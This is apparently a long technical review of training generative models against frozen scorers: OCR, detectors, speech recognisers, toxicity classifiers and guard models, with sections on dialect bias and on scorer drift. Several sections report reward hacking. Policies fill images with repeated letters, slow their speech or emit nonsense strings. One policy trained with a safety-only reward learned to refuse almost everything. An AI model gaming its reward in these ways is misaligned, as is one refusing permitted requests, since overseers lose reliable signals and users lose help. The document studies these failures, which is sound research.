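ArtifactReward improved the total score in every setting, mostly by raising realism. With HPS on the smaller policy, realism rose from 0.45 to 0.58 while the aesthetic rating fell from 0.61 to 0.55, which is consistent with the policy giving up some of its exaggerated colour. A second benchmark, judged by two fine-tuned language models, also showed gains in every setting for the smaller policy.

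The columns without ArtifactReward fit poorly with the claim that all these runs were reward hacking. Every reward raised the smaller policy's total and its realism rating. GPT-4o rated the smaller policy better overall, even though its pictures still contained malformed objects and some other scores fell.

The larger policy gained much less from the same scorers. HPS lowered its total from 0.469 to 0.451 and its realism from 0.55 to 0.47, and the detector did not change its total. A capability ceiling would produce this pattern, because a scorer that can still improve a weak policy would do little to improve a stronger one. The comparison only suggests such a ceiling, since it covers a single pair of policies and uses a model as the judge. The mixture also still helped the larger policy considerably, so two scorers together may not have the low ceiling that one has alone.

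### What a detector can teach

Detectors may still be effective for training models on the things they measure. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) examined a public version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained using Flow-GRPO with rewards from GenEval, a benchmark that checks pictures with an object detector. The reward averages separate scores for the count of each object, its colour and its position relative to another object. Zhang and Liu tested the model on 553 prompts outside its training set, with 32 pictures for each.

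Training raised the share of correct pictures from 16% to 94% on prompts about spatial relations, such as "a cup left of an umbrella". The starting model failed all 32 attempts on 31 of the 100 relation prompts, and the trained model got those prompts right 93% of the time. A single picture from the trained model also beat the best of 128 from the starting model, as chosen by the same detector.

Credit for position is all or nothing, so a group of pictures provides no signal about arrangement if none of them has the right one. Flow-GRPO drew 24 pictures for each prompt, so if each picture had a 2% chance of being correct, about 62% of groups would contain no correct picture. But the model seems to fail on different relation prompts for the same reason, which is that it largely ignores words such as "left of" when it lays out objects. The proposed explanation is that successes on easier prompts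 correct this shared fault, which improves results on the harder prompts as well.

On single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colours, training mostly made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already do. One picture from the trained model was as good as the best of 4 to 10 from the starting model. This is useful, but a developer could get much of the same benefit without training, by generating several pictures and using the detector to pick the best.

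The detector's categories caused some prompts to fail permanently. The policy drew "a purple bear" as a purple toy, which the detector labelled "teddy bear", a separate category from "bear". All of these pictures failed, but they passed when Zhang and Liu scored them against "teddy bear" instead. The failures were false rejects, at least for a user who would accept a toy. Because all the pictures failed in the same way, the reward could not guide the policy toward one that would pass.

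With the KL penalty, the policy kept drawing the purple bear as a toy, which was a reasonable reading of the prompt but scored lower. A version trained without the penalty adapted to an arbitrary boundary between two of the detector's labels and drew the kind of bear that the detector accepted, in one pale style.

The detector that supplied the reward also produced the success rates, so they are proxy scores. This is probably a minor problem for "a cup left of an umbrella", because the detector only has to find two common objects and compare their positions. The rates don't show whether the cup has two handles.

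### Masks, boxes and the strength of the scorer

Some image generators take a layout as well as a prompt. The layout can be a set of boxes, or a segmentation mask that assigns each pixel to a class such as "wall" or "bed". A frozen perception model can recover the layout from the generated image, and the reward measures how closely the recovered layout matches the requested one.

*ControlNet++* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used a frozen segmentation model to train ControlNet, an add-on that makes Stable Diffusion 1.5 follow a mask. The segmentation model labelled each pixel of the output, and the loss penalised every pixel whose label differed from the mask. The gradient of this loss was passed back through the segmentation model to train the generator. Storing the gradients for a full 50-step generation would have taken about 340 gigabytes of memory per picture, so the researchers added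 a little noise to a real training photograph, had the generator remove it in one step, and scored the result. This also keeps the scored pictures close to real photographs, which probably makes the generator less likely to learn to produce pictures that the segmentation model misjudges.

The experiments tested three segmentation models of different accuracy as the scorer. Accuracy is measured by mean IoU, the intersection over union of the predicted and true regions, averaged over all classes. A fourth model, Mask2Former, evaluated the final images. Its mean IoU is 56.0%, well above that of any scorer.

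| Scorer | Scorer's accuracy | Policy's result |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.6 |
| DeepLabv3 with MobileNetV2 | 34.0 | 32.0 |
| FCN with ResNet-101 | 39.9 | 40.4 |
| UperNet with ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 43.6 |

More accurate scorers gave better results, and training with the weakest one did slightly worse than training with no reward. UperNet was the best scorer even though its image encoder was smaller than FCN's. The last two columns measure different things, so a higher number for the policy does not mean that it overtook its scorer. The scorer's accuracy was measured on real photographs with human labels, while the policy's result comes from running Mask2Former on generated pictures.

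This is one of the cleaner comparisons of scorer strength, because the generator and task stayed the same and an independent, stronger model judged the outputs. But the comparison is small, with only three scorers that also differ in design, so it can't establish how results depend on scorer accuracy. The drop below the baseline is also only 0.6 points.

Li and colleagues deliberately chose scorers weaker than the evaluator to separate real improvement from adaptation to the scorer's preferences. They could do this for masks and depth maps, but for line drawings and edges they had to use the same model as both scorer and evaluator, so those gains are harder to interpret.

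They also tested the generator without using a segmentation model to score its pictures. They generated pictures from human-labelled masks and trained a new segmentation model on them, which should learn more if the pictures match their masks. The model trained on pictures from the rewarded generator was 1.2 points better than one trained on pictures from plain ControlNet. When added to a set of real pictures, the rewarded generator's pictures raised accuracy by 1.8 points, while plain ControlNet's raised it by almost nothing. The improvement therefore seems to be real, but it depended on keeping the generator's original training loss, because training on the reward alone severely distorted the pictures.

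Li and colleagues left out boxes because no pretrained ControlNet for boxes was available, but reinforcement learning can use boxes directly. *Think, Plan, Paint* adds two rewards to cover gaps in its box-matching reward. One compares the number of objects found in each region with the number requested. The other penalises objects of the requested kind that appear outside their regions. Without such a penalty, a policy could scatter extra copies across the picture to make it more likely that one lands in the right box.

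*EchoGen* (2026) uses no separate detector. A single model draws a picture from a list of boxes and then locates the same objects in its own picture, and the reward depends on the difference between the two sets of boxes. The scorer improves or deteriorates along with the policy, so it cannot become outdated the way a frozen detector can. But drawing and locating share the same weights, so an error about what a "toaster" looks like could affect both and go unpenalized.

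### Rewards from text readers

Rendering text in images seems ideal for a frozen scorer because the prompt contains the exact words and optical character recognition (OCR) is a mature technology. *TextRefine* (2026) lists Seedream 2.0 and 3.0, X-Omni and BLIP3o-NEXT among the image generators trained with rewards from text readers.

The usual reward starts from the *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another:

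S = 1 − Nₑ / Nₜ

Here Nₑ is the edit distance between the requested text and the text the reader returns, and Nₜ is the length of the requested text. If the prompt asks for a sign with "OPEN DAILY" and the reader returns "OPEN DALY", one of ten characters is missing, so the score is 0.9.

*Towards Visual Text Design Transfer Across Languages* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler reward to train a generator that draws single letters in the style of a film poster, so that a designer can carry the style over to another script. The reward was the probability that an OCR model gave to the intended letter, and the generator exploited it by filling the picture with many small copies of that letter.

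The likely reason is that OCR models read small letters better. Choi and colleagues had to shrink each picture to 25 by 25 pixels for their evaluation because the OCR models could not read larger characters. A picture full of small letters would have given the OCR model letters it could read.

The fix was to multiply the reward by a penalty on the number n of characters that the same OCR model detected:

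d(n) = e^−(n−1)

The corrected reward is unchanged for a single letter but falls to 37% of its full value for two copies and below 2% for five. Accuracy on English letters was 45% without the OCR reward and 72% with the corrected one, and on Korean letters it rose from 22% to 66%. A different OCR model measured these results, so they do not merely reflect quirks of the one used in training.

The text reader correctly identified the small letters as the requested letter and could count them. The exploit worked because the reward didn't require a single letter, much as the reward for pictures that compress badly didn't require an animal. The exploit was therefore easy to fix with information the scorer already supplied.

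Later rewards include similar protection from the start. In *VAR RL Done Right*, Sun, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained NextFlow, an image generator with 7 billion parameters, using a reward based on PaddleOCRv5's readings. When PaddleOCRv5 finds several copies of a requested word, the reward uses the lowest of its confidence values, so that repeating a word does not raise the reward. Another term penalises surplus and missing characters. The share of words that the benchmark's own text reader recognised correctly rose from 55% to 78%, and the CLIPScore rose slightly.

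### Readers that correct what they read

A fault in the shape of a character is harder to fix, because the text reader's output may not show it. *TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. Readers often return the intended character when the picture shows a damaged one, because they rely on what the text ought to say. They also tend to skip regions that are too blurred or distorted to read. The policy loses no reward when the skipped region contains unwanted scribble, so a sign with the right words and a line of gibberish underneath can get the full score.

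A useful text reader has to recognise a letter in any font, on a crumpled receipt or half behind a lamp post, so it is trained to ignore differences in shape. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TextVerifier* that a badly drawn English letter often turns into another letter, which changes the word and lowers the score, while a Chinese character with an extra stroke usually still reads as the intended character. In one of their examples, the text reader PP-OCRv6 gave a clearly wrong character a confidence above 0.99.

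Zhu and colleagues tested whether existing models could count the malformed characters in generated pictures. They counted an answer as correct if it was within about 30% of the true number. The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of reported faults that were real with the share of all faults that the model found.

| Model | F1, English | F1, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
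| PP-OCRv5 | 0.000 | 0.024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.107 | 0.059 |
| GPT-5 | 0.170 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| TextPecker, built on Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.862 | 0.925 |

The zero for PP-OCRv5 is not very informative, because an ordinary OCR model has no way to mark a character as malformed. The result for Qwen3-VL is more informative, because that model received the same instructions as TextPecker and found 94% of the well-formed Chinese text in a companion test. It still detected almost none of the defects.

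TextPecker is the same 8-billion-parameter model after further training on about 1.4 million examples. Some came from generated pictures in which people had marked the damaged characters, and others from a program that deleted, swapped or added strokes. The rise from 0.032 to 0.862 without added parameters is strong evidence that this blind spot comes from training, not size. GPT-5, a far more capable model overall, also did poorly. These results are a reason to doubt rewards such as the one in *TextAlign* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to judge whether the letter shapes are intact, unless someone has tested that particular model on damaged letters.

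Zhu and colleagues then trained three image generators with Flow-GRPO, once with an ordinary text reader as the scorer and once with TextPecker. In each cell below, the first number is the share of characters without visible defects, and the second measures how well the text matches the request.

| Policy | Starting model | Ordinary reader | TextPecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, English | 0.671 / 0.265 | 0.940 / 0.462 | 0.959 / 0.506 |
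| Flux.1-dev, English | 0.672 / 0.336 | 0.976 / 0.602 | 0.988 / 0.719 |
| Qwen-Image, English | 0.964 / 0.729 | 0.989 / 0.827 | 0.992 / 0.837 |
| Qwen-Image, Chinese | 0.933 / 0.810 | 0.953 / 0.874 | 0.973 / 0.897 |

The ordinary text reader did surprisingly well, cutting the share of malformed characters in Stable Diffusion's English text from 33% to 6%, although it cannot report that a character is malformed. Badly formed English letters evidently cause enough misreadings to give the policy a useful signal. In Chinese, the ordinary reader left 4.7% of Qwen-Image's characters malformed, compared with 2.7% for TextPecker, which fits the argument of Chen and colleagues about the two scripts. This kind of blind spot is partial, and its size depends on how often a fault the reader cannot detect also causes one it can.

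Training on TextPecker generally worked better than training on the ordinary reader, but not in every case. TextPecker supplied the measurements in this table as well as the reward, so they favour it. The benchmarks' own metrics show less consistent gains. On one benchmark, Stable Diffusion's word accuracy was 0.51 after training with the ordinary reader and 0.60 with TextPecker. On another, Qwen-Image scored 0.949 with the ordinary reader and 0.945 with TextPecker. Even by TextPecker's own measure, Stable Diffusion's text matched the request less closely after training on TextPecker (0.59) than after training on the ordinary reader (0.67).

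In a more direct comparison, Zhu and colleagues kept the reward formula fixed and changed only the text reader. Flux.1-dev's score for matching the request rose from 0.64 with PP-OCRv5 to 0.70 with TextPecker. They also note that training on text rewards alone makes the pictures less attractive, whichever reader is used.

A text reader trained to find defects can err in the other direction, by rejecting correct characters. Chen and colleagues tested TextPecker on 7,358 generated Chinese characters, of which people had marked 642 as wrong. It found 76.5% of the errors, but only 48% of the characters it flagged were wrong, so it caught about 490 real errors and made about 530 false rejections. Zhu and colleagues, who developed TextPecker, found that it performs poorly on heavily stylised fonts. If the false rejections fall mostly on decorative lettering, a policy trained on TextPecker would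 learn to write in plain type instead.

Chen and colleagues say the false alarms occur because TextPecker does not receive the character that the prompt requested. Their own scorer, TextVerifier, receives the intended character and compares the drawn one with stored examples of it in many fonts. Part of its training data came from early and late versions of an image generator in training, whose drawings of the same character served as worse and better examples without human labelling. TextVerifier reached an F1 score of 0.84 on their benchmark, against 0.59 for TextPecker, with 0.36 billion parameters instead of 8 billion. As a reward in Flow-GRPO training, it further reduced rendering errors. Chen and colleagues built both the scorer and the benchmark, but such a large lead for a much smaller model suggests that scale is not what a scorer needs most.

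### Speech recognisers as scorers

In speech synthesis, a frozen speech recogniser plays much the same role as the text reader. It transcribes the policy's recording of a sentence, and the reward depends on how closely the transcript matches the sentence. According to *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025), systems trained this way tend to slow down, because slow speech is easier to recognise. As with the repeated letters, the recogniser transcribes slow speech correctly, but the transcript contains no information about pace. The paper adds a penalty equal to the relative difference between a recording's length and the median length in its group, so a recording 20% longer than the median loses 0.2.

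A speech recogniser that outputs ordinary spelling can miss pronunciation errors. The Japanese word 市場 is pronounced "ichiba" when it means a street market and "shijō" when it means a financial one. The recogniser can return 市場 for either, so a voice that says "ichiba" in financial news may still earn full reward. *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards* (2026) therefore uses a recogniser fine-tuned to output kana, the script that spells out sounds, and compares its transcript with the correct reading of the sentence. *SwanVoice* (2026) uses a recogniser of individual speech sounds and tones for the same reason, since many Chinese characters also have more than one pronunciation.

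## Language models trained or steered by toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier can only learn to predict how people rated earlier texts. People disagree about what is rude, so it has no right answer to match, whereas a text reader's output can be checked against the wording in the prompt. In 2019 Jigsaw published 1.8 million reader comments from the Civil Comments platform, each with the share of its raters who called it toxic. In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did and as non-toxic if none did, which gave them about 144,000 toxic comments and 1.26 million non-toxic ones. They then fine-tuned BERT, a language model for reading text rather than writing it, to predict the label from the comment's words, without the conversation around it.

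Developers use such scores to filter training data, steer a trained model as it generates text, or reward a model in reinforcement learning. All three can pass on the classifier's errors, but only reinforcement learning gives the policy thousands of rounds to find texts that the classifier misjudges. The best evidence about dialect comes from filtering and steering, so applying it to rewards requires a further inference.

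### Filtering and steering

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues tested a training filter, an output filter and a steering method on a DeepMind language model with 1.4 billion parameters in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). For the training filter, they scored documents from a large web corpus with Perspective API and trained new models only on documents that scored at most 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest cut-off left 22% of the documents. For the output filter, the model wrote up to four continuations of a prompt, and a BERT classifier picked the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. This is a form of best-of-n selection. The steering method, PPLM (plug and play language models), adds a small classifier that takes the language model's internal state as input. At each step, the classifier's gradient pushes that state toward non-toxic text.

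The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| Intervention | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Strictest training filter and output filter | 8% | 1% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

Human raters confirmed that toxicity had fallen. At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per setting, and their average ratings fell roughly in step with Perspective's scores. But after the strongest interventions, the raters found most of the continuations that Perspective scored as likely toxic to be harmless. Of the continuations that scored above 0.5 from the model trained with the strictest filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

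When an intervention reduces toxicity, harmless texts make up a larger share of what a classifier flags, partly because fewer toxic texts remain. Suppose a classifier catches every toxic text and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are toxic, it flags 109, including 9 harmless ones. If the intervention cuts the toxic outputs to 2, it flags 12, including 10 harmless ones. The classifier's error rates haven't changed, but it is now a poor target because lowering the score further will mostly remove harmless text.

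### The cost to African-American English

Welbl and colleagues measured the side effects by loss, the average negative log probability that a model gives to each token of human-written text, so lower is better. The strictest training filter raised the loss to about that of an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, less than a third of the filtered model's size. Removing 78% of the documents would probably do some harm however they were chosen, but the harm was uneven. On tweets, the unfiltered model already had a higher loss for African-American English (5.53) than for white-aligned English (4.77), and filtering widened the gap. Filtering also raised the loss more on Wikipedia sentences about actresses than on those about male actors, though the unfiltered model predicted both equally well.

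They then used the tweets as prompts. With the unfiltered model, 72% of prompts in African-American English led to at least one high-scoring continuation, compared with 59% of those in white-aligned English. The strictest filter lowered these figures to 22% and 14%. Human raters saw no such gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average toxicity ratings were 0.11 and 0.10 before filtering and 0.02 and 0.04 after it. These averages come from only 100 texts each, and an average can differ from a measure based on the worst of 25 continuations. Still, Perspective most likely scored the dialect itself as somewhat toxic.

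Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern in GPT-2 medium, which has about 350 million parameters. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on non-toxic tweets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets with identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim".

Stronger detoxification widened the gap between the dialects. GeDi, another steering method, adjusts the model's word probabilities using those of a second, smaller language model. Without GeDi, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues raised GeDi's strength, the ratio reached almost 400. The increase looks smaller in loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, but the gap still grew from about 1.1 to 6 per token, which means the model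 could barely predict African-American English.

Crowdworkers also compared short continuations from the detoxified models with those from the original GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. They judged the continuations less toxic with every method, but the detoxified models did worse on topic, fluency and style when the prompt was in African-American English. They preferred GeDi for staying on topic half as often with those prompts as with white-aligned ones.

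Loss can also miss this kind of harm. Welbl and colleagues prove a bound for output filters. If a filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the loss per token on a text of n tokens by at most

−(ln ε) / n

A badly biased filter that rejects 99 of every 100 texts about women (ε = 0.01) would raise the loss on a 100-token text by at most 0.046 per token, which is hard to notice when the loss is above 3. A small rise in loss therefore doesn't prove that a filter treats groups equally.

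### From the ratings to the trained model

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to two biases in the rated comments. Raters who don't know African-American English often mistake it for rudeness, and much of the abuse online targets minorities, so the names of these groups appear unusually often in toxic comments. If 10% of all comments are toxic but 30% of those containing the word "gay" are, a classifier that can't distinguish an attack from a mention minimises its training error by scoring every comment with the word at about 0.3. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's early tests.

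A training filter with a cut-off of 0.05 would delete all of those comments, and even a small increase in scores for dialect is enough to push harmless documents over that limit. Steering makes the model avoid the same words as it writes, and a reward would make them less probable with each update. The model can inherit the classifier's blind spot without any sign of it in the score, which doesn't get worse when a model loses its command of a dialect and may even improve.

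The evidence points to the human ratings, rather than a small or weak classifier, as the main cause of the bias. The bias appeared with PPLM, whose classifier works on the language model's own representation of the text. It also appeared when Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 without a classifier, on comments that people had rated non-toxic. However, they did not correct the ratings and repeat the experiment. Outsiders can't settle the question for Perspective, because Jigsaw never documented who rated its training comments.

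### Rewarding a model with a less biased classifier

Faal and colleagues tried to improve the classifier before using it as a reward. Their BERT scorer had 110 million parameters, almost as many as the policy, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They trained it simultaneously to detect toxicity, name its type, and recognise mentions of gender, religion, race and sexual orientation, making six tasks in all. Learning to recognise a mention of Islam, for example, was meant to make the scorer less likely to treat that mention as a sign of abuse. The extra tasks raised its F1 on toxic comments from 0.77 to 0.89. Only its toxicity output served as the reward.

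After reinforcement learning with this reward, the share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 20 fell from 70% to 4%. With Wikipedia prompts, the share fell to 1.8% for both African Americans (from 45%) and European Americans (from 37%). Perplexity stayed close to the original model's for most groups but rose by a third for prompts about religion.

These are large improvements, but they don't show that the dialect problem is solved. The prompts were sentences about minorities, not written by them, and Faal and colleagues tested no dialect. They used only Perspective for grading, not human raters. They also didn't train a second policy on the ordinary single-task classifier, so reinforcement learning itself could have closed the gap by driving all the scores close to zero.

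Removing the KL penalty exposed the scorer's limits, as the policy then wrote strings such as "Recomm Recomm Recomm". Such strings aren't toxic, so the problem was a reward that didn't require the text to make sense.

Researchers still use small classifiers this way. *RL-IF* (2026) describes a run that trains GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, using a RoBERTa hate-speech classifier from 2021 to compute the reward. The classifier is much smaller than GPT-Neo, since RoBERTa models have at most about 355 million parameters. The reward is the classifier's raw output for "not hate", which has no upper limit, so GPT-Neo can keep raising it long after its texts have become civil. The run uses a separate classifier for evaluation to guard against reward hacking, but that classifier is for Danish and the prompts are in English.

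### Dialect in newer reward models

Most chatbots now learn from general reward models, which predict the answer people would prefer. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of these models, with up to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers where the preferred answer was known. They used software rules to translate the prompts and answers into African-American English. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average after translation, and fell significantly in 12 of the 17 models. All 17 scored the original answers above the translated ones, even when the prompt was in the dialect.

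The translations may explain some of this. Students who speak the dialect had rated the naturalness of such rule-generated text at only 3 out of 5. When Mire and colleagues used pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets, six reward models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African-American English and two had no clear preference. However, those texts had no prompts, which is unusual for reward model input.

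Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found weaker and less stable biases in ten reward models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model scored the same correct answer to a reasoning problem twice, once with the problem written in standard English and once in African-American English. Eight of the ten models had a significant average gap between the two scores, but all the effects were small and their direction depended on the task. Answers scored higher with standard English on algorithm problems and with African-American English on logic and planning problems.

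The two results are compatible, but Mire and colleagues' result matters more for training. Yang varied the dialect of the problem and kept the answer fixed. Under GRPO, a penalty that depends only on the prompt cancels out within each group of answers, but a penalty on the answer's dialect remains and would teach the policy to reply in mainstream English. Neither Mire and colleagues nor Yang trained a policy to test this.

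### Safety classifiers as rewards

Since about 2023, developers have increasingly replaced toxicity classifiers with guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to judge whether a reply helps someone do harm. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in which the guard model and the policy it scored each had 4 billion parameters. All the training prompts were harmful requests. One version of the policy got a reward of 1 for a safe reply and 0 otherwise. The other got a helpfulness score from a second model, with heavy penalties for unsafe replies and for refusals. Two models not used in training judged the results, which are shown here for the policy without step-by-step reasoning.

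| Reward | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Safe, by WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Safety only | 99.7% | 100% | 96.6% |
| Safety, helpfulness and refusals | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

With the safety reward alone, the policy learned to refuse almost everything. The guard model correctly classified these refusals as safe. Later reward designs often correct for this over-refusal. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), for example, adds a separate reward for answering requests that only sound dangerous.

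In the last row, WildGuard, itself a guard model, found 2% of the replies unsafe, while the general model Qwen3-235B found 13.5%. Qwen3-235B also judged the starting model more strictly, so some of the gap comes from its stricter standard. But guard models also tend to miss the same harmful replies. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a reply is harmful. Of 267 replies that people had labelled harmful, Jev passed 30 as safe with high confidence. WildGuard also missed 16 of these 30, and another guard model, Llama-Guard-3, missed 15. By the paper's estimate, Jev and Llama-Guard-3 would have shared only about 3 misses if their errors were independent. Jev never confidently flagged a harmless reply, whereas the toxicity classifiers erred on dialect by flagging harmless text.

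Lee and colleagues then used Jev to train two policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters. When the reward was one minus the probability of harm, the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 runs, with Qwen3Guard as the reference. It mostly fell more slowly than the harm Jev caught, so the remaining harm was increasingly of the kind Jev misses, as expected if the policies inherited its blind spot. When the reward was rounded to 0 or 1, the passed harm increased in both runs, which suggests adversarial exploitation. Rounding may have this effect because a reply with a 40% probability of harm gets the same reward as one with 1%, so the policy isn't rewarded for becoming safer than the threshold requires.

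These findings are weakened by the reference model, Qwen3Guard, because much of the harm it measured was probably false alarms. People checked replies from late in training that Jev had passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, and judged only 13.3% of them harmful. Even the best language models that Lee and colleagues tried caught at most one of the ten harmful replies, so a bigger judge would not have removed this blind spot.

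### Perspective API as a standard that moved

Perspective's scores for the same text can change over time, though researchers treated them as fixed for years. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts, the 2020 benchmark from which Welbl and colleagues and Faal and colleagues took prompts. The benchmark had 21,744 toxic prompts by its published scores, but only 11,676 when Perspective rescored it in February 2023.

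Changes of this size can obscure the effects researchers want to measure. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored outputs from UDDIA, a detoxification method published only months earlier, its average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. They found no announcement that would explain the drop. A new method scored after such an update could seem about ten points better than an old one scored before it, even if it were no better. In HELM, a public ranking of 37 language models, one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place when they rescored its old outputs.

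Comparisons within one paper usually remain valid when Perspective changes, because researchers score all the outputs at about the same time, but comparisons across papers usually don't. Welbl and colleagues took their GPT-2 figures from the 2020 benchmark paper, so their reported improvement over earlier work may partly reflect changes to Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring, and to rescore old outputs before comparing them with new ones.

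Rescoring does not help when the same tool is used for both training and evaluation. In their survey, Hartmann and colleagues count 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. A model trained on text that Perspective rates as acceptable will score well when Perspective evaluates it, even where Perspective is wrong. Welbl and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using their own classifier to filter outputs, but that classifier was trained on Jigsaw's rated comments. Their human raters were a more independent check and exposed the false rejects.

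Nobody will be able to score text with Perspective after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts, but not to see how Perspective would have scored a new policy's outputs. Toxicity results for new models will therefore not be directly comparable with a decade of older results.

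The replacements also have problems. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI can change its moderation model without changing the name it is offered under, as happened with Perspective. Version numbers make such changes manageable. When Jev moved to a new version, Lee and colleagues rescored all 4,324 of their test items for 14 cents and found that the two versions agreed on at least 98% of the items in every dataset. Public weights help more, because anyone can rescore old and new texts with the same model years later. But a classifier whose weights never change is subject to scorer drift, as a fixed image scorer is when it scores the output of newer generators.

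## Experiments that vary the size of the scoring model

A capability ceiling is easiest to detect when researchers keep the policy and task fixed, swap one scorer for another, and measure the result with something other than the scorer. Li and colleagues did this with three segmentation models, but those models also differed in design. Several other teams have compared scorers from a single family that differ mainly in parameter count. They usually find that larger scorers train better policies, though the improvement varies a great deal, and some changes to a scorer's training matter as much as its size.

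### A humanoid rewarded by CLIP

Rocamonde and colleagues gave their simulated humanoid eight tasks, each defined by a single sentence. They trained controllers from four random starting points for 10 million steps and kept the version with the highest CLIP reward. One of the researchers watched 100 episodes per task and counted each as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. The success rate was 100% for kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits, 64% for hands on hips, and zero for crossed arms and standing on one leg. Standing on one leg may be impossible for a robot with round feet.

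Keeping the version with the highest proxy score makes this a fairly demanding test, because adversarial exploitation should be most visible in that version. But the only rater was an author, who may have been generous with borderline poses.

The paper also proposes a correction to the CLIP score. An image of a kneeling robot matches the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling" partly because it shows a robot at all, which has nothing to do with the task. The correction uses a second sentence, the baseline, which is just "a humanoid robot". Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the task sentence, the baseline and the image, all scaled to length 1, and let L be the line through b and g. The reward is

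R = 1 − ½ ‖ α · proj_L(s) + (1 − α) · s − g ‖²

When α is 0, this is the ordinary CLIP score, and when α is 1, it depends only on how far the image lies along the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling". Intermediate values usually agreed best with human labels, and the correction helped small CLIP models most. Five tasks succeeded without the correction, and the three that had failed still failed with it.

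For kneeling, Rocamonde and colleagues repeated the training with four CLIP models, using two random starting points for each.

| CLIP model | Approximate parameters | Success at kneeling |
|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 0.1 billion | 0% |
| ViT-L-14 | 0.4 billion | 0% |
| ViT-H-14 | 1 billion | 0% |
| ViT-bigG-14 | 2.5 billion | 100% |

All these scorers were far larger than the policy. The paper does not give the size of the humanoid's controller, but its controller for a simpler task, driving a car up a hill, had two layers of 64 units, or about 4,500 weights. The three failures therefore show that a scorer thousands of times larger than the policy can still fail to teach it a pose. They are not examples of a small model failing to supervise a large one.

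### Why a smooth improvement produced a jump

The scorers themselves improved gradually. Rocamonde and colleagues labelled a set of images as kneeling or not kneeling and measured how closely each CLIP model's scores followed the labels. Their measure, the EPIC distance, reduces in this case to

D = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

where ρ is the correlation between the scores and the labels. It is 0 for perfect agreement and about 0.71 for none. The distance fell almost in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, with no sign of a threshold between 1 and 2.5 billion parameters.

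The correlation depends on averages, whereas training pushes the policy toward whichever reachable pose scores highest. In an invented example, a small scorer gives kneeling images 0.24 on average and other images 0.22, but gives a deep crouch 0.25, so the policy learns to crouch instead of kneel. A larger scorer gives kneeling 0.26, the crouch 0.25 and other images 0.22 on average. The average gap has grown only from 0.02 to 0.04, but kneeling now scores highest, so success rises from 0% to 100%. The success rate can jump in this way for any policy that approaches the maximum of its reward.

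The choice of test images probably made the curve look smoother too. They all came from the training run that used the largest scorer, so they would not include poses that a policy found by exploiting a smaller one, and the smaller scorers may have done worse in their own training runs than the curve suggests. The half-an-episode rule for success could also turn gradual progress into a jump, but the raw counts of kneeling time show the same sharp difference between the two largest models.

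The model size at which the jump occurs depends on how the scene looks as well as on the task. With the simulator's original colours and camera, even the largest CLIP model produced only 36% success at kneeling. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle to 100%. In the car task, training failed on the plain background and succeeded once the hill looked like a mountain. CLIP learned from web images, and making the picture more like those images seems to partly substitute for using a larger model. The model-size experiment covered one task and four models, with two runs each, so it shows that a jump can happen but gives little guidance on where to expect the next one.

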